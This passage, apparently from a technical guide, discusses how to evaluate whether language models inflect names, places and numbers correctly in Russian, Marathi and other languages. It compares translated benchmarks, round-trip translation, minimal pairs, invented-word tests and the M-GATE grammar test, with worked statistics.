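5. Have a native speaker write down all acceptable forms before the system runs.

The test uses three names because one may be untypical. If a system fails on half the names in a group, testing one name will miss the problem half the time, while testing three will miss it only one time in eight.

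The second step normally takes a linguist, but a cheaper method is to have a native speaker write "in X" for 50 or 100 names and then sort the names by what changed. In Marathi, this would put Mumbai, Pune and *Bharat* ("India") in three different groups without anyone having to name the rule. The method requires no corpus, so it suits languages with few or no annotations in CLSE.

Here is a small Russian set of 20 inputs. Each block keeps the rest of the sentence fixed as far as possible and varies one slot, so that an error points to a particular cause:

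| Sentence and slot | Value | Correct Russian | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The forum took place in [place]" | Moscow | v Moskve | regular feminine name |
| | Kazan | v Kazani | feminine name of another class |
| | Grozny | v Groznom | name that inflects like an adjective |
| | Cheboksary | v Cheboksarakh | plural name |
| | Sochi | v Sochi | name that looks plural but does not inflect |
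| | Vladimir | vo Vladimire | shape of the preposition |
| | Malta | na Mal'te | choice of preposition |
| "The [event] took place in Moscow" | conference | Konferentsiya proshla | feminine verb |
| | meeting | Soveshchanie proshlo | neuter verb |
| | talks | Peregovory proshli | plural verb |
| "a table for [person]" | Ivan Schmidt | dlya Ivana Shmidta | a man's foreign surname inflects |
| | Anna Schmidt | dlya Anny Shmidt | the same surname does not inflect for a woman |
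| | Nikita Kovalenko | dlya Nikity Kovalenko | the first name inflects, the surname does not |
| "[person] booked a table" | Nikita | Nikita zabroniroval | a man's name that looks feminine |
| "It is [number] kilometres to the restaurant" | 1 | 1 kilometr | singular |
| | 2 | 2 kilometra | form after 2, 3 and 4 |
| | 5 | 5 kilometrov | form after 5 and above |
| | 11 | 11 kilometrov | exception to the last-digit rule |
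| | 21 | 21 kilometr | singular after a large number |
| | 1.5 | 1,5 kilometra | decimals |

The crude program that got all seven European capitals right gets only two of these seven places right, Moscow and Sochi. It leaves Kazan and Cheboksary unchanged, gives Grozny a nonsensical ending, and wrongly puts *v* before Vladimir and Malta.

The set is too small to estimate an error rate, and it leaves out most of the case system because places appear only in the prepositional and people only in the genitive or nominative. Adding *k* ("to", which takes the dative) and *s* ("with", which takes the instrumental) would extend it without new names. Numbers would also require different noun forms after a preposition. "In 2 restaurants" and "in 5 restaurants" both use *restoranakh*, while "in 21 restaurants" uses the singular *restorane*.

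Names are better left out if speakers differ on whether to inflect them. For the Moscow airport and its town, many Russians say *v Domodedovo*, while others inflect the name and say *v Domodedove*. If such a name is included, the answer key must list both forms, or the test will penalise correct Russian. Babarytskyi and colleagues excluded items on which usage handbooks disagreed, and when both of their raters rejected the answer key for a pair, they removed the whole group it belonged to. They set this rule in advance, so they could not drop an item just because the models did badly on it.

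The tester should count outputs that avoid inflection, such as *v restorane "Pushkin"*, separately from correct and incorrect inflections. If a system avoids inflection in 40 of 100 outputs and makes no mistakes in the rest, only 60 outputs are evidence that it can inflect correctly.

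## What translated English benchmarks measure

Developers who report how well a new model handles other languages often use translated English tests of knowledge or mathematics, and rarely use tests like the 20 Russian inputs above. The best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. One multilingual version, Global MMLU, covers 42 languages. MT-AIME24 contains translated problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition.

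Answers in MMLU are letters and answers in MT-AIME24 are whole numbers, so neither benchmark checks the sentences a model writes. A model that always writes *v Moskva* instead of *v Moskve* for "in Moscow" could still get full marks on the Russian versions. It has to read Russian, but a reader can usually understand a sentence without paying attention to every ending.

### Mathematics, knowledge and user ratings

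In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested whether such scores predict what users think of a model. They used three openly available models of similar strength, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in two variants. The "thinking" variant writes out its reasoning before answering, and the other answers directly. The user ratings came from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

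They used MT-AIME24 and INCLUDE, a set of multiple-choice questions in 44 languages, many of them from local exams. They also tried round-trip translation, the method that M-GATE uses to test meaning. These are the rank correlations across the six variants, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order:

| Multilingual test | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | English mathematics (AIME25) | 0.94 |
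| MT-AIME24 | user ratings | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE | English knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.83 |
| INCLUDE | user ratings | −0.26 |
| Round-trip translation | user ratings | 0.94 |

A model's rank on MT-AIME24, a multilingual mathematics test, was almost the same as its rank in English mathematics and had no clear relation to users' opinions of the model. Thinking variants scored over 20 percentage points higher on the test than their non-thinking counterparts, but users often rated them no better.

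INCLUDE's questions were originally written in their own languages, but its ranking still followed English knowledge, so translation can't be the only problem. A question about local history or traffic law mainly tests whether the model knows the fact, whatever language the question is in.

With only six variants, these correlations are less precise than they look. The formula for a rank correlation is

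ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For six models this becomes 1 − Σd²/35. A correlation of 0.94 means that Σd² is 2, so the two rankings are identical except that two neighbours have changed places. One more swap of neighbours would lower it to 0.89 or 0.83.

With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The correlations of −0.09 and −0.26 are therefore compatible with no relation, and don't show that users prefer lower-scoring models. The 0.83 also falls just short, although it is significant on the one-sided test that Skorobogat and colleagues used (p = 0.029). The six variants also aren't independent, since they come from three model families. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and rely partly on a separate error analysis.

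For that analysis, researchers sorted the wrong answers of Qwen3-235B's thinking variant by hand. In French, Russian and Thai, every error on MT-AIME24 came from faulty reasoning rather than from misunderstanding the problem. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese came from wrong or missing facts. Results were similar for four other models, where misunderstood questions rarely made up more than 25% of the errors in mathematics or 10% on INCLUDE.

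Most of the models also reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. One of them, Qwen3-32B, replied to Swahili mathematics problems in Swahili only about half the time. The score would not reflect this, because a correct number counts the same in either language.

The error analysis is good evidence that strong models understand the questions. It doesn't measure how well they write, because Skorobogat and colleagues examined why answers were wrong but not the grammar of the surrounding text.

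### Faulty translations and translationese

Some faults in translated tests come from inflection. *Recovered in Translation* (Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev, 2026) examined translations of several English tests into Eastern and Southern European languages. Global MMLU's questions and answer options had been translated separately, which produced Ukrainian options that did not fit the question grammatically. People had corrected only about 20% of the benchmark's machine-translated text.

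Agreement can also give away the answer. Winogrande, a test of everyday reasoning, has sentences with a gap and two options. An item might read "The book did not fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too big", with the options "book" and "suitcase". English grammar allows either. In Russian, "was" has to be *byla* for the book (*kniga*, feminine) and *byl* for the suitcase (*chemodan*, masculine). If the translator writes *byla*, a model can choose "book" from the verb ending alone, without reasoning about size. A careless translation with *byl* would make the grammar point to the wrong answer.

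Yukhymenko and colleagues had language models translate each question together with its answer options. In their most thorough method, a model writes several translations, ranks them repeatedly with the candidates listed in different orders, and corrects the best one. With five candidates, this takes 11 calls to a model per question. Small and mid-sized models scored higher on the new translations than on existing ones, by an average of 3.4 percentage points on Winogrande and 0.9 on MMLU. The average gain was 1.4 points in Bulgarian and 3.9 in Greek, so part of the difference between languages on the older tests may come from translation quality.

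A higher score doesn't prove that a translation is better, because a word ending that gives away the answer would also raise the score. But a model judge from a different company rated the new Ukrainian MMLU translation better for 62% of questions and the Global MMLU version better for 14%. Machine translation still has limits, as in Bulgarian, where models scored higher on a professional translation of Winogrande than on the automated one.

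Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* that models were less accurate on questions with translation errors, even after the researchers controlled for faults in the English original and for whether the model answered the English version correctly. A low score in Marathi may therefore be partly due to translation errors.

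Even a translation without errors can contain translationese, traces of the source language that make it read differently from text written by a native speaker. For example, English speakers say "He put his hands in his pockets", while Russian speakers normally leave out both possessives and say *On zasunul ruki v karmany*. A translator who follows the English may write *On zasunul svoi ruki v svoi karmany*, which has the correct endings but sounds foreign.

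Translationese matters most when a test compares a system's output with a translated reference text, because output that sounds like English then tends to match the reference better. The competition in Irish, Welsh and Maltese made this kind of comparison. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which traces of translation raised scores and changed the ranking of systems.

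### Tests written in the language

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann and colleagues also tested whether translated questions can replace native ones. They gave 29 models a translated MMLU and seven sets of questions originally written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian or Lithuanian. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of models are in the same order on both tests:

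| Native test | Language | Agreement with translated MMLU | Top five models in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and professional exams | Swedish | 0.89 | 5 |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 5 |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 5 |
| Broadcaster's quiz | Norwegian | 0.85 | 4 |
| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 3 |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 0.72 | 3 |
| Facts about Sweden | Swedish | 0.51 | 3 |

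A tau of 0.89 means that the two scores put about 19 of every 20 pairs of models in the same order, and 0.51 means about three of every four. Some agreement is inevitable, because the models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion and large models tend to do better on everything. After allowing for size and for reading comprehension in the language, the researchers found the translated score still helped predict the native one in six of the seven comparisons, although two of the six results were fragile. In the seventh, on facts about Sweden, it did not help significantly (p = 0.24).

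Translated MMLU was worst at predicting results on the Swedish facts test, the native test closest to ordinary writing. This is also the only test in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing from a list, so Thellmann and colleagues can't tell whether the agreement is low because of the local content or the open format.

High agreement between scores on a translated test and a native one doesn't show that either measures language ability. A Swedish medical exam and a translated American one both test medicine, and the model can answer both by choosing a letter. Writing questions in the language instead of translating them helps test inflection only if the questions are about the language.

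For the grammar part of M-GATE, which includes Nepali, Assamese and Tamil, Burkert and colleagues wrote sentences that use features English lacks. A model has to judge whether each sentence is correct. In Khmer, for instance, "two sets of clothes" requires a particular counting word for clothing. Translating an English test would not produce a question that checks whether a model knows this word.

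Writing separate test items for each language is expensive. Burkert and colleagues hired three professional linguists for each of the 30 languages and asked each linguist for about 50 sentences. The other two reviewed each sentence, and about one in six failed. In Tamil, too few passed, so the linguists had to write more. Each language ended up with 100 items. Because the items differ between languages, a score in Nepali can't be compared with one in Tamil.

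### The case for translated tests

*Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez et al., January 2026) estimates that fewer than 30 languages have a comprehensive set of tests that did not come from machine translation. Without translated tests, most languages would therefore have no tests. Translation is also cheap, and it gives the tests in every language the same content. By contrast, INCLUDE might test German on driving rules and French on something else, so a difference between the two scores may only reflect the difference in subject.

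Because a translated benchmark has the same questions as the original, comparing a model's scores on the two versions partly separates language ability from subject knowledge. In a hypothetical example, model A scores 90% on MMLU in English and 78% in Marathi, while model B scores 78% and 75%. Model A scores higher in Marathi, but it loses 12 points from English to Marathi, while model B loses only 3. The smaller loss suggests that B performs nearly as well in Marathi as in English, and that A is ahead because it has more subject knowledge. Translation errors contribute to both losses, so neither loss measures Marathi ability alone.

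Issaka and colleagues proposed using a model's translation quality to predict its scores on other multilingual tests, which takes even fewer resources. They compared 14 models on nine tests and scored translations from English with seven automatic measures. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, the median correlation between translation quality and test scores was 0.91 with the best measure. Translation quality predicted reading comprehension especially well, with a correlation of 0.94 across 115 languages. The median correlation over all the measures was lower for mathematics (0.72) and for the INCLUDE test (0.62).

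These results seem to contradict those of Skorobogat and colleagues, who found that mathematics and knowledge scores had little to do with language, but the two studies made different comparisons. Issaka and colleagues calculated each correlation across languages within a single model. Phi-4's mathematical ability is roughly the same whether the problem is in French or Swahili, so differences between its scores largely reflect how well it handles each language. Skorobogat and colleagues compared different models, whose mathematical ability varies. A translated test can therefore help identify a model's weak languages, even if it is a poor guide to which model is best in Marathi.

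Some of the correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. A language with little text on the web tends to get both poor translations and poor test scores, so the two can correlate even if one doesn't measure the other. The reading comprehension test also takes its passages from FLORES-200, one of the collections that Issaka and colleagues used to measure translation. A few of the correlations are based on only three languages. The researchers recommend using translation quality only as a first screening, followed by specific tests.

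### Round-trip translation

Translation tests ordinarily need a human translation for comparison or a judge who knows the target language. Round-trip translation needs neither, because the judge, which can be another language model, only has to compare the original English text with the English that comes back. The text can also be new, so the model being tested is unlikely to have seen it in training.

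Skorobogat and colleagues wrote or selected 200 difficult texts for their version, including research abstracts, slang and passages with implied meanings. A model judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one such as invented content. A text passes if it scores at least 80 out of 100. Their full benchmark, Lost in Translation, sends each text through a chain of four languages, such as Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi, before returning it to English. The chain makes the test harder, but the final English text doesn't show which language caused an error.

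The 0.94 correlation with user ratings comes from a simpler version that used one language at a time. The languages were Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, which all have plenty of text. The result is encouraging for Russian, though it rests on a ranking of only six variants. It doesn't show that round-trip scores predict Marathi speakers' ratings, and these scores fall sharply in languages with little text.

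User ratings are also an indirect check on grammar. People on LMArena vote on how useful, clear and pleasant to read an answer is, as well as on its grammar, so a test could predict their votes without detecting any wrong word endings.

### Errors that disappear on the way back

Suppose the English sentence is "The conference took place in Moscow". The table shows four Russian translations and the English that a competent model would probably return:

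| Russian translation | Problem | English after the round trip | Does the judge see an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konferentsiya proshla v Moskve | none | The conference took place in Moscow | no |
| Konferentsiya proshla v Moskva | wrong case | The conference took place in Moscow | no |
| Konferentsiya proshyol v Moskve | wrong gender on the verb | The conference took place in Moscow | no |
| Konferentsiya proshla v Minske | wrong city | The conference took place in Minsk | yes |

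English doesn't mark the case of "Moscow" or the gender of "took place", so errors in either disappear when the text is translated back into English. Only the translation that names the wrong city loses points, even though its grammar is perfect. A round-trip score therefore measures whether meaning is preserved and can miss most inflection errors. Translating back into English also hides the error when a Marathi translation attaches "in" to Pune without changing the name's form, or when a Czech assistant switches between the masculine and feminine forms of "I found".

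Translating a model's output into English reveals some wrong endings. In Russian, *Sobaka ukusila cheloveka* means "The dog bit the man", and *Sobaku ukusil chelovek* means "The man bit the dog". If a model confuses the two, the English translation will also be wrong. But few endings in a restaurant assistant's replies change the meaning this way, because the preposition and word order usually make it clear.

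The method can also underrate a model, because the same model translates both ways and may write good Russian but mistranslate it back into English. It may also make two mistakes that cancel out. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge both problems in their round-trip test, and instruct the judges to ignore differences in wording and style as long as the meaning is the same. Three professional linguists scored 300 of these round trips, and their average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of the model judges. This supports using model judges to compare meaning. It doesn't test whether they can detect bad grammar in the other language, because both the linguists and the model judges saw only the English.

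Skorobogat and colleagues argue that current models have largely overcome the traditional objections to round-trip translation. They tested models on 60 extra sentences with idioms, ambiguous words and confusing syntax, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark (a correlation of 0.95). They noticed that strong models often reproduce an awkward phrase when translating back into English instead of repairing it, because they are prompted to translate faithfully.

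This is a reasonable answer for idioms. If a model translates "raining cats and dogs" word for word into Russian, a faithful translation back may preserve the odd result for the judge to see. But a wrong case ending is lost in translation because English has no equivalent error. A faithful translation of *v Moskva* is still "in Moscow". The matching rankings don't rule out this problem, since Skorobogat and colleagues scored both sets of sentences by comparing English texts.

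For example, one Czech sentence that Burkert and colleagues published with their grammar test means "We must avoid these unnecessary mistakes in the future". The Czech verb for "avoid" takes the genitive, but the sentence has the dative *těmto zbytečným chybám*. The English translation is the same for either case.

Across the 82 model configurations tested, round-trip and grammar scores correlated at only 0.56, so each accounts for less than a third of the variation in the other. GPT-5 models were among the best translators but did poorly on grammar, while Mistral's models were among the weakest translators but scored in the upper half on grammar. Part of this gap may arise because models judge sentences in the grammar task instead of writing them. Even so, a tester who chose a model by its round-trip score alone could easily pick one that is weak at grammar.

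Round-trip translation produces an intermediate Russian text, which a tester can save to check the names and verbs. But this check requires a person or program that can recognise correct Russian, which round-trip translation otherwise makes unnecessary.

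## Testing a model's grammar directly

Translation into English hides most wrong endings, so researchers have to test grammar by examining forms in the language itself. They mainly do this by comparing the probabilities a model gives to a correct and a faulty sentence, asking the model to inflect an invented word, or asking it whether a sentence is correct. These tests measure different abilities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

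### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one element, which makes one of them ungrammatical. Here is a Russian pair:

- *Konferentsiya proshla v Moskve* ("The conference took place in Moscow")
- *Konferentsiya proshla v Moskva* (the same, with the wrong case)

A language model gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a sentence is the product of these, which researchers usually write as a sum of logarithms:

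log P(sentence) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + …

The model passes if the correct sentence has the higher total. These two sentences are identical up to the last ending, so only the probabilities of the endings affect the comparison. If the model gives *-e* a probability of 0.6 after *v Moskv-* and *-a* a probability of 0.02, the correct sentence is 30 times as probable as the wrong one.

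The size of the difference doesn't count. A model that gave *-e* 0.5 and *-a* 0.4 would also pass, although it would write *v Moskva* 40% of the time if it picked endings at random according to their probabilities.

*RuBLiMP* (2024) provides 45 sets of 1,000 Russian sentence pairs. It takes correct sentences from ordinary text, introduces errors by rule, and screens out material that models might have seen in training. Otherwise, a model could prefer the correct sentence just because it had memorised it.

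*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) automated the process for 101 languages and produced more than 128,000 pairs. The program finds a subject and its verb in the annotated sentences of Universal Dependencies, looks up a form of the verb with a different number, person or gender, and swaps it in. For example, "The boys walk" becomes "The boys walks".

The program also has to check that the swap creates an error. In the annotated Dutch text, 98.9% of verbs that follow a plural subject are plural. In Turkish only 16.1% are, because Turkish speakers normally use the singular verb there. A Turkish pair that treated the singular as wrong would count a model's correct answer as a mistake.

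Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 models and found that scores depended strongly on the model's size and on how common the language was in its training data. The extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant sometimes lowered scores.

MultiBLiMP tests only subject-verb agreement, which is fairly easy. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that even the Goldfish models, with 125 million parameters, averaged 95.8% on it across European languages. MultiBLiMP also doesn't test the endings of names, and in Marathi it would mostly miss the past tense, where the verb agrees with the object instead of the subject. A set of pairs by Kryvosheieva and Levy (2025) for the similar pattern in Hindi, mentioned by Jumelet and colleagues, would be a better starting point for Marathi.

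An easy test can hide differences between models. In the Ukrainian test by Babarytskyi and colleagues, models did well on subject-verb agreement and very badly on forms of address. Three of the 19 models were versions of Google's Gemma 3 that other developers had trained further on Ukrainian, and the researchers compared two of these with the exact models they came from. The extra training greatly improved forms of address and reduced phrases copied from Russian, but it did not change the agreement score at all, so a test of agreement alone would have shown no effect from the training.

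### Length and answer order

The Ukrainian form used to address someone is often longer than the dictionary form, by 0.46 tokens on average. Each extra token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower. A common correction is to divide the sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens. In an invented example, the wrong sentence has a log-probability of −20.0 over 10 tokens and the correct one has −21.5 over 11. Dividing by length gives −2.00 for the wrong sentence and −1.95 for the correct one, so the correct sentence now scores higher despite its lower total.

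With this correction, the average score on forms of address rose from 15% to 32%, still well below the 50% that guessing would give. One of the models adapted to Ukrainian reached 95%. The low scores therefore come mostly from the models' preferences, not from the length of the words. But the correction also lowered the average score for subject-verb agreement from 95% to 89%, so testers should report scores with and without it.

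Many commercial models don't provide sentence probabilities, so testers often show the model both sentences, labelled A and B, and ask which is correct. Babarytskyi and colleagues asked about every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence both times for fewer than 5% of the pairs, so they nearly always picked the same letter. One model had the third-highest accuracy but chose the same sentence both times for fewer than 20% of the pairs.

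All 19 were small open models from families released in 2024 and 2025. Some of those trained to follow instructions were much more consistent. Larger models may not have this problem, but asking every question in both orders is an easy way to check.

### Invented words

A model that correctly produces *v Moskve* may have memorized it. To rule this out, a tester can ask the model to inflect a made-up word. The psychologist Jean Berko used this method with children in 1958, showing them a drawing of a creature called a "wug" and asking what two of them would be called. Since the children had never heard the word, those who answered "wugs" must have been applying a rule.

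*Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how to invent words for Turkish and Finnish. In Turkish, a program keeps the last vowel and last consonant of a real word and replaces the other letters at random, choosing common letters more often. Suffixes depend on the end of the word, so the invented word should inflect like the original. For example, *deniz* ("sea") could become *moliz*. "In the sea" is *denizde*, so the expected answer is *molizde*.

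This works less well if the spelling doesn't determine the form. Here is the same method applied to three place names:

| Real name | "in X" | Invented name | Expected form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vologda (Russian) | v Vologde | Mirugda | v Mirugde |
| Kazan' (Russian) | v Kazani | Lupan' | v Lupani or v Lupane |
| Pune (Marathi) | Punyat | Birune | Birunyat, perhaps also Birunet |

Russian names that end in a soft sign, written here as an apostrophe, can be feminine like Kazan or masculine like Yaroslavl (*v Yaroslavle*), so the question has to give the gender of Lupan'. Marathi speakers may leave the stem of an unfamiliar name unchanged, as they do with many foreign names. The tester should therefore ask several native speakers for the form before scoring any model.

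Even trained annotators can disagree about invented words. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.91 for the invented Turkish words but only 0.78 for the Finnish ones.

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared people and language models in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish. It reports that English was the hardest of the four for people and Catalan the hardest for the models. In English, both people and models sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of the invented word "sungus", on the pattern of "fungi". Only people made typing errors or replaced an invented word with a real one, such as "computer" for "fomputer".

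Four languages are too few to separate the effect of community size from that of grammar, but the contrast between Catalan and Spanish suggests that community size may matter. The two languages are closely related and both form most plurals with *-s*, yet errors were rare in Spanish and more common in Catalan, which has far fewer speakers and much less text. The models included ChatGPT-3.5, which is now very old, so the ranking of languages is more useful than the scores.

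This is probably the most realistic of the three tests for an assistant that has to mention new restaurants, because the name of a restaurant that opened last week is effectively an invented word. It is less useful for an assistant that only mentions cities from a fixed list, because memorised forms work as well there as forms derived by rule.

### Error detection and M-GATE

The grammar task of M-GATE, published in August 2026, is the largest recent test of whether models can recognise errors. For each of 30 languages, it has 100 sentences written by three linguists, 50 of them correct and 50 faulty.

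One example from outside the scored set is the ungrammatical Finnish sentence *Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen* ("We were supposed to go to Thailand"). Finnish expresses "to" with an ending. *Thaimaa* contains *maa* ("land"), which becomes *maahan*, so the correct form is *Thaimaahan*. *Thaimaaseen* wrongly follows the pattern of longer words such as *vapaa* ("free"), which becomes *vapaaseen*. Three of the five models used to select sentences accepted the incorrect form.

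The model sees one sentence at a time and has to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether it has any grammar or spelling issues. Burkert and colleagues score the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses four counts:

- true positives (TP), faulty sentences that the model reports as faulty
- false negatives (FN), faulty sentences that it accepts
- true negatives (TN), correct sentences that it accepts
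- false positives (FP), correct sentences that it reports as faulty

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect score is 1, chance is 0, and −1 means that every answer is wrong. On average, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78% of the faulty sentences and accepted 58% of the correct ones. For a set of 100 sentences, this gives:

| | Model reports an error | Model accepts the sentence |
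|---|---|---|
| 50 faulty sentences | 39 (TP) | 11 (FN) |
| 50 correct sentences | 21 (FP) | 29 (TN) |

MCC = (39 × 29 − 21 × 11) / √(60 × 50 × 50 × 40) = 900 / 2,449 ≈ 0.37

The published MCC is 0.36 because Burkert and colleagues calculate it for each language and then average the results. This model answered 68% of the questions correctly, although an MCC of 0.36 sounds very low.

The researchers tested 53 models in 82 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro (released in February 2026) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) tied for first place with 0.36, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) with 0.30. Even at their best settings, 29 of the 53 models scored at or below chance. The lowest score was −0.34, for Qwen3 235B (July 2025).

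A score of 0 can also mean that a model gave the same answer to every question in a language, because the researchers assign 0 in that case. Mistral Large 3 scored exactly 0.00 in 29 of the 30 languages. The median model scored −0.02, so a model that always answered "No" would rank in the upper half. This partly explains why Mistral's models ranked higher on grammar than on translation.

More reasoning usually raised scores. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.18 at the high setting. But reasoning lowered Grok 4.20's score from 0.20 to −0.03, even though it improved the model's translations. Across three runs at default settings, a model's best and worst accuracy in a language typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice the difference expected by chance. Any report of a score should therefore include the model's name, its reasoning setting and the number of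 runs.

### Results by language

The table shows average scores for M-GATE's three resource tiers, from languages with the most support to those with the least, and for six individual languages:

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | GPT-5.4, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tier | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.31 |
| Middle tier | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.21 | −0.10 |
| Lowest tier | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
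| Czech | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.49 | −0.06 |
| Polish | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.39 |
| Nepali | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Icelandic | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Finnish | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.37 |
| Khmer | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.26 | −0.39 |

GPT-5.4 scored lowest in the languages with the most text, the opposite of what one would expect if the scores measured overall ability. This is probably because the linguists had to find sentences that models got wrong. In German or Japanese, where models handle the ordinary rules correctly, those sentences had to be unusually difficult. The table therefore doesn't show that Polish is harder for models than Czech.

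Comparisons between models within one language are fairer but imprecise. Burkert and colleagues give a margin of about 0.03 to 0.04 for a model's average over all 3,000 sentences. Each language has only 100 sentences, so the margin for a single language is about √30, or 5.5, times as wide, roughly 0.2. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 in Czech (0.67 and 0.49) could therefore be due to chance.

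M-GATE includes neither Russian nor Marathi. The closest languages it includes are Czech and Polish for Russian, and Nepali and Assamese for Marathi. The encouraging Nepali scores don't carry over to Marathi, because Nepali doesn't change the stem of a place name, and the Nepali sentences may have been easier.

### What the near-chance scores show

A sentence could enter the test only if at least two of five models got it wrong: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. The linguists tried each sentence on these models as they wrote, and the company paid only for sentences that qualified. Each language had 110 to 140 valid sentences, and the researchers chose mainly those that the most models got wrong.

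This selection explains how a model can score below chance. The researchers chose sentences that models like those five get wrong, so a model with the same weaknesses will get many answers wrong. The median score was 0.19 on sentences that two of the five models got wrong, 0.00 on those that three got wrong, and −0.35 on those that four or five got wrong.

To see how models do on easier material, Burkert and colleagues tested five configurations on 541 sentences that had fooled at most one of the five models:

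| Model | Main test | Easier sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −0.16 | 0.68 |

If a test has equal numbers of faulty and correct sentences, and a model makes as many mistakes on one kind as on the other, an MCC of 0.94 corresponds to 97% correct answers and 0.68 to 84%. The models that score very poorly on the main test are therefore good at recognising many errors.

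Leaving out every sentence that fooled two or more models biases this set toward easier errors, although Burkert and colleagues describe them as typical errors without adversarial selection. Scores on ordinary text probably lie between the two columns, but neither set is a random sample of the errors that people or models make.

The models' tendency to accept faulty sentences also needs careful interpretation. With each model at its best setting, the models reported an error in 45% of sentences, although half had one. On average, they caught 44% of the faulty sentences and accepted 54% of the correct ones. But the sentences that fooled four or five models were more often faulty than correct, which alone would produce some of this imbalance. In most languages, the linguists also found it harder to write correct sentences that models would reject than faulty ones they would accept, which suggests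 that the tendency is real. Its size is uncertain, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, leans the other way, reporting an error in 60% of sentences.

The selection could also have favoured some companies' models. When the researchers rescored each company's models using only sentences that had qualified without that company's own model, Meta's scores rose by 0.11 more than those of other companies, and xAI's and DeepSeek's by 0.07 more. Google's and OpenAI's hardly changed, so the top of the ranking seems sound.

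The researchers work for RWS, a language-services company that employs human linguists and so has a commercial interest in showing that models can't replace them. The test sentences are private to keep them out of training data, so outsiders can't rerun the test. The company did publish its results on easier sentences, even though they weaken its most striking finding.

### Recognising an error and making one

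M-GATE's grammar task tests whether a model can judge sentences, not whether it can write them. A model that accepts *Thaimaaseen* might still write *Thaimaahan*, because writing depends on which form the model assigns the highest probability, while judging requires it to detect and report an error in existing text. Minimal pairs are closer to writing because they use the same probabilities the model uses to choose words. But they compare only two forms in a fixed sentence, while a model writing freely can avoid the difficult form altogether.

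Asking a model about grammar can also underestimate its grammatical ability. Burkert and colleagues cite English experiments by Hu and Levy (2023) in which the model's probabilities showed more of this ability than its answers to direct questions. In a small Mandarin experiment, direct questions did better, with about 80% accuracy compared with about 60% from probabilities. Neither method is clearly better outside English.

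Many of the faulty sentences in M-GATE contain mistakes that native speakers often make. Such mistakes are common in training text, so a model may accept and write them. The errors that matter most for the restaurant assistant are of a different kind, such as *v Moskva*, which native Russian speakers don't write and a model that has read plenty of Russian is unlikely to write either. A model can therefore do badly on M-GATE and still inflect common city names correctly, and a good score would not show that it can inflect rare ones.

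A tester can find out how the two abilities relate by using the same names for both. The model first writes a sentence with each name. In a new conversation, it then judges a correct and a wrong version of that sentence. If it accepts the correct version, the result for each name falls into one of four groups:

| | Reports the wrong version | Accepts the wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes the right form** | No problem with this name | Can write the name, but shouldn't check other text |
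| **Writes the wrong form** | Asking it to check its own sentence may help | Needs a stored form or a rule in the prompt |

Nobody seems to have published a count of wrong endings in Russian or Marathi text written by 2026 models. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) rates the answers of Russian-speaking models on criteria that include literacy and the absence of speech errors, but these ratings can't be converted into errors per hundred sentences. Neither can the Marathi grammar ratings from BhashaKritika, and the models it rated are now old. Dušek and Jurčíček counted errors in Czech, but in the output of small systems from 2019.

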